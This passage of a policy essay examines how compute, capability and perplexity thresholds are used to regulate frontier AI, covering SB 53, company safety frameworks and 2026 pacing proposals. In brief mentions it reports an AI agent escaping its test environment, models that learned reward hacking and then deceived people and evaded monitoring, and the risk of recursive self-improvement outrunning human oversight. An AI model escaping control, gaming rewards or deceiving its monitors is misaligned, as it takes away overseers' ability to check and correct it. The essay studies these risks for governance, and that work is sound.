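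| Number of users | Extra duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU | After release | Developers of open-weight models may not know it |

They advise starting from the purpose of the rule. A government that wants to spare start-ups can use company size, one that wants to stop misuse should look at test results, and one that worries about disruption across society should count users. Because test results and user numbers become available late, compute can serve "as an initial filter", much as Heim and Koessler had recommended. The AI Act allows this mixture on paper. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider its test results, the size of its training data, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

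A rule that combines a compute threshold with tests is weakest at the tests, which the biology and hacking trials showed to be hard to interpret and quick to go out of date. Companies already use such tests in their own safety frameworks, and SB 53 leaves each large developer to set its own capability thresholds. A combined rule therefore leaves the hardest judgement to the testing stage, where regulators have the least practice.

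California's Department of Technology must review the first stage by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, recommending whether to update the definitions in SB 53 so that they still describe developers at the frontier. It must consider comparable rules elsewhere, the views of interested parties, how early a developer can tell that the law will apply, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the last three, but the list does not include how dangerous models below the threshold have become.

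## Capability thresholds in company frameworks and the 2026 pacing proposals

Several companies set capability thresholds before California required any. They wrote them into safety frameworks, which commit a company to particular safeguards once its models can do particular things. These thresholds should identify dangerous models more accurately than training compute does, because they are based on the dangerous ability itself and compute is only a proxy for it. They are also harder to apply, because someone has to find out whether a model has the ability.

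### From a harm to a test

A company that sets a capability threshold starts with a harm, such as the release of an engineered virus. It names the ability that would let people who could not previously cause that harm do so, designs a test for that ability, and decides in advance which safeguards to add if a model has it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, gives the example of an uplift trial in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack. The company has to choose the safeguards before testing because, once it has spent heavily on training a model, it has a strong incentive to find the results reassuring.

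In 2025 the three best-known frameworks all had a threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic's applied to a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. OpenAI's applied to a model that gave people with a similar background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind's, in its September 2025 version, applied to a model that gave attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

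These similar-sounding thresholds differ in what the company has to show. Anthropic and OpenAI describe a person and a task, which a trial can simulate. Google DeepMind describes a change in expected harm, which is close to the definition of marginal risk. Measuring that change requires an estimate of how many people would try to cause the harm.

OpenAI has two levels. A model is "High" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and "Critical" if it could open "unprecedented new pathways". A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development. The levels separate differences of degree from differences of kind, which raises the problem described at the start. The British cyber agency found nothing new in the methods of the autumn's AI-assisted attacks. Strictly, the attacks only amplified an existing pathway, even though cheap expert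 labour had removed a protection that badly maintained servers depended on.

### "Net new"

OpenAI also uses an explicit novelty test to decide which risks its framework should track. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

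OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines an outcome as "net new" if the same kind of attacker could not already cause it, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, as its example of existing tools.

Scale, attacker and cost are the most useful part of this definition. If OpenAI had asked only whether an attack was possible in 2021, it could have dismissed most hacking, since expert teams could already break into company networks. Asking whether an amateur could have done it for $168 gives a different answer. But almost any improvement passes this test. A program that writes junk email for a tenth of the old price would also count as new, because nobody could have produced the email at that cost before. The other four tests, mainly severity, therefore have to exclude trivial novelties.

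Persuasion shows how, under this list, a danger can be new and still fall outside the framework. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but dropped it in April 2025, leaving it to the company's usage rules for customers. Chatbots that out-argue champion debaters are surely new in scale and cost. But a slow change in public opinion is neither instantaneous nor clearly irreversible, and it is hard to say how many deaths it might cause.

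Fortune (2025) reports that the same update replaced an earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. Some safety experts praised the clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns.

### Ruling an ability in or out

A test can show that a model has an ability, show that it lacks it, or be inconclusive. For example, a company might commit to adding safeguards if its model at least doubles a novice's chance of success. Three invented trials with 95 per cent confidence intervals illustrate these outcomes.

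| Trial | Estimated uplift | Confidence interval | Does the model double success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large trial, weak model | 1.2 times | 0.9 to 1.6 | Almost certainly not |
| Small trial, unknown model | 1.2 times | 0.4 to 3.6 | Nobody can tell |
| Large trial, strong model | 3 times | 2.3 to 3.9 | Almost certainly |

The middle case is the most common. The interval in the eight-week laboratory trial of 2025 ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so it does not rule out a doubling either.

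The wording of a company's rule determines what happens after an inconclusive trial, and it affects how much evidence anyone collects. If safeguards apply only once the company has shown that the ability exists, an inconclusive trial lets the model through without them, and a small, cheap trial is more likely to be inconclusive. If safeguards apply unless the company has shown that the ability is absent, an inconclusive trial leaves them in place, so the company has a reason to pay for a better trial.

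Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy ranked safeguards in AI Safety Levels, and ASL-3 called for measures to stop people using a model to make weapons and stronger protection against theft of its parameters. Anthropic had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, though people using it still made serious errors in their plans for acquiring a weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold, but it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and adopted it as a precaution. Anthropic explains that its policy lets it apply a higher standard even when it is not sure a model needs one, and that it had been preparing the safeguards since Sonnet 3.7.

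OpenAI did much the same two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Acting under uncertainty was sensible here because the safeguards were narrow. Blocking conversations about weapons inconveniences some biologists and hardly anyone else. The same approach would be much harder to defend if crossing the threshold meant withdrawing the model.

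A threshold also stops distinguishing between models once its tests are too easy to rule anything out, because every later model then gets the stronger safeguards. The company then needs a higher threshold and a harder test. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4, it said the model did not need ASL-4, but it had not yet published the safeguards for ASL-4.

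### Does danger arrive at a line?

Most abilities improve gradually, and so do the chances of success at each step of an attack. A threshold therefore usually doesn't separate harmless models from dangerous ones exactly.

If an attack has 20 steps and a model is equally reliable at each, a few small improvements in that reliability can still steeply raise its chance of completing the whole attack.

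| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

This table shows no sudden change at any point, but someone who tested only models at 80 and 99 per cent would think the ability had appeared from nowhere. Britain's AI Security Institute saw something similar on its hardest simulated network, where OpenAI's July model failed every time and its successors a few months later never failed. Companies release models at intervals, so the public sees jumps even when progress is smooth.

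A capability threshold is therefore better understood as the point at which a company must make a decision than as the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The company should set it well below the level it fears, to allow for the next model's improvement and for any abilities its testers failed to draw out. The size of that margin is a guess. If reliability rises from 90 to 99 per cent in one release, a threshold at 95 gives no warning.

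### When the tests run out

Tests become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI follows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent that year, GPT-4 scored 86.4 in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Two models that both score 90 per cent may differ slightly or enormously in ability.

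Epoch AI tries to get around this with its Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks. Its statistical model scores an AI system higher for doing well on difficult tests, and rates a test as more difficult if capable systems fail it. Because some systems have taken both old and new tests, the index can compare systems that have no test in common.

This gives a continuous scale, but its steps are hard to interpret. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain as going from 115 to 130, because the spacing comes from the statistical model. A company can set a threshold at 150 on such a scale, but it can't tell from the score what a model at 150 can do to a hospital's network. For that it needs tests of the dangerous task itself, and in biology those tests have been running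 out.

Companies then rely on judgement, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Toh and Jain (2026) observe in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that developers' assessments under their own frameworks are fast but lack independent verification. They would prefer bodies such as national AI safety institutes to certify the results.

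OpenAI writes the threshold, decides whether the model has crossed it, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The last decision has the vaguest standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for High models "super vague" because OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk without saying how much assurance would suffice. An outside auditor could check whether OpenAI ran its tests properly, but would struggle to show that it had broken that promise.

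### A baseline made of rivals

A company can also make its model look safer by comparing it with other companies' models. If a rival's chatbot already gives the same help, the new model adds little, so by that comparison it may need few safeguards. The rival can then make the same argument for its next model.

If five companies each release four models a year, and each release may raise the existing risk by up to 10 per cent, the risk after a year could be 6.7 times what it was. A company can also split one large step into small ones. A model that raised the risk by 46 per cent would fail the test, but four successive versions that each raised it by 10 per cent would pass and produce the same total increase.

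OpenAI's 2021 baseline prevents this because it does not change when a rival releases something. Measured against a fixed baseline, the twentieth release shows the whole 6.7-fold increase. But the baseline gets more artificial every year, and testers can't easily tell how much of the change since 2021 came from AI and how much from, say, cheaper laboratory equipment.

All three companies nevertheless left themselves some freedom to respond to rivals. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, check that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February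 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate the steps it would take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether others adopt them.

There is a serious argument for these clauses, although they look self-serving. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and attackers succeed 10 times in every 1,000 attempts if at least one model has no safeguards, but only twice if both have them. If company A adds safeguards alone, attackers switch to company B and still succeed 10 times, so company A has annoyed its customers without protecting anyone.

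But Company B can reason the same way, so both leave their models unguarded, and eight attacks succeed that neither company wanted. Each company is right about the effect of acting alone, so the argument supports a joint rule much better than doing nothing.

The argument also assumes that attackers can switch easily between models. For a criminal, a paid service that requires a real name and reports suspicious users is a poor substitute for a free model. The argument does not apply to accidents during development, when a model escapes its developer's control, because nobody has to choose that model for the harm to occur. If five developers each run an independent 2 per cent risk of such an accident in a year, the chance of at least one is 9.6 per cent, and it falls to 7.8 per cent if one developer stops. The risks are probably not independent, since developers use similar methods, but a rival's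 recklessness does not reduce a developer's own risk.

### Limits that everyone would share

In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading companies began asking for joint rules. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Much of the concern was about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones, faster than people can follow.

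OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles: that companies should agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that a company should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each successive threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more able.

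Altman and Brockman want the same rules for all companies so that cautious ones do not fall behind. They say that when OpenAI paused its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, it did so alone and "at a real competitive cost". This is another example of the two-company problem.

These limits would differ from the thresholds in the companies' frameworks, where a biological threshold depends on one feared ability. Altman and Brockman would limit general capability and base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They worry about losing a constraint that has held until now, people's ability to check the work of their machines.

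Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not give a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That seems too harsh for an opening proposal that suggested a measure, but the proposal does not yet limit anything because it gives no number.

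### Perplexity in numbers

The measure is *perplexity*, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model is given a text it was not trained on and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next.

One model gave the four correct tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The product is 1/64, and the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.83. This means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 2.83 equally likely options. A better model gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.25, for a product of 1/25 and a perplexity of about 2.24. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

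Engineers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, here 1.04 and 0.80, and call it log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or *loss*. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), although they gave competitors a clearer view of its position. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of them. The last two columns below assume natural logarithms.

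| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The differences look tiny, and no one could have guessed from them that one small step would bring fluent conversation and another would bring new mathematics. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. A limit needs such predictions because it is meant to stop companies before the next ability arrives.

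Time is also short. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted lines to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a model nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI said the test set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement.

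A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training compute because it doesn't become obsolete as algorithms improve. If a company finds a way to get the same result with a ninth of the compute, the model's perplexity doesn't change. The company can also watch perplexity fall during training and stop at the limit.

### What perplexity misses

The figure covers only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve and an offer to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies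 towards more reinforcement learning.

极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports the numbers behind the first objection. The index in the last column is Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken it, while the much more capable o3 would have complied with it. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, though their index rose from 130 to 140. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

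Pretraining at OpenAI changed little in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on perplexity just below GPT-4's level would have allowed almost all of that period's progress, including the move to models that reason step by step. It would have had much more effect in 2026, when pretraining began to improve again. Perplexity tracked the feared abilities fairly well in some years and hardly at all in others, and companies can influence how closely it tracks them in the future.

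Kaplan worries about reinforcement learning because of that influence. It teaches a model to do whatever earns a reward, which may not be what its developers wanted. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic found that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also deceived people and evaded monitoring in other situations. A limit that made pretraining scarce would make companies rely more on reinforcement learning, which produces this behaviour. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods and apply them as soon as the limit rose.

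Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that such a limit could be gamed, since somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would comply with any limit because it would fail to predict every Z and so score very badly on ordinary text.

Comparing companies is difficult even if they are honest. Models cut text into tokens differently. If two models are equally good at predicting a file and each has a total loss of 900, one that cuts the file into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, and one that cuts it into 900 tokens has a loss of 1.00 per token. Dividing by the number of characters would solve that problem, but OpenAI also measures perplexity on its own private code, which no other company has, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

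Pachocki acknowledged most of these difficulties, including that perplexity isn't tied to tests anyone could act on, and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered a simple version in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They thought it was a good option but not the best, and would use it alongside other measures. That seems right. Such a limit would slow an important, fast-moving source of progress for everyone, and could do so without requiring agreement on what the next dangerous ability will be.

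### Amodei's outline for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government would have the power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

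The speed limit is the most unusual element because it restricts how soon a company can use a model, not how capable the model can be. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. If each generation normally took 90 days to produce its successor, a 75-day wait would cut the number of generations in a year from about four to a little over two. The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait.

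This rule targets recursive self-improvement more directly than a limit on perplexity does, because it slows the loop in which models build models. The extra weeks would let people examine each model before relying on it. But someone still has to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last one, and a company in a hurry could divide a large improvement into several too small to count. The baseline would then drift again unless regulators compared each model with the last one that had gone through the waiting period.

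Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause carelessly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts that careful management by companies can reduce the risks as much as Amodei believes.

After the first essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raised the suspicion that the companies are designing rules to suit themselves. It noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader most. A law with outside testers partly answers this objection, but much depends on who chooses the testers and what they are allowed to examine.

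Anthropic says it has begun working with evaluators inside the company and plans to let them check the figures it publishes about itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three such figures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first is closer than perplexity to the ability that alarms Amodei and Kaplan, but it is much harder to define, because a company has to decide how much of a discovery to credit to the engineer who asked the question and how much to the model that ran the experiments.
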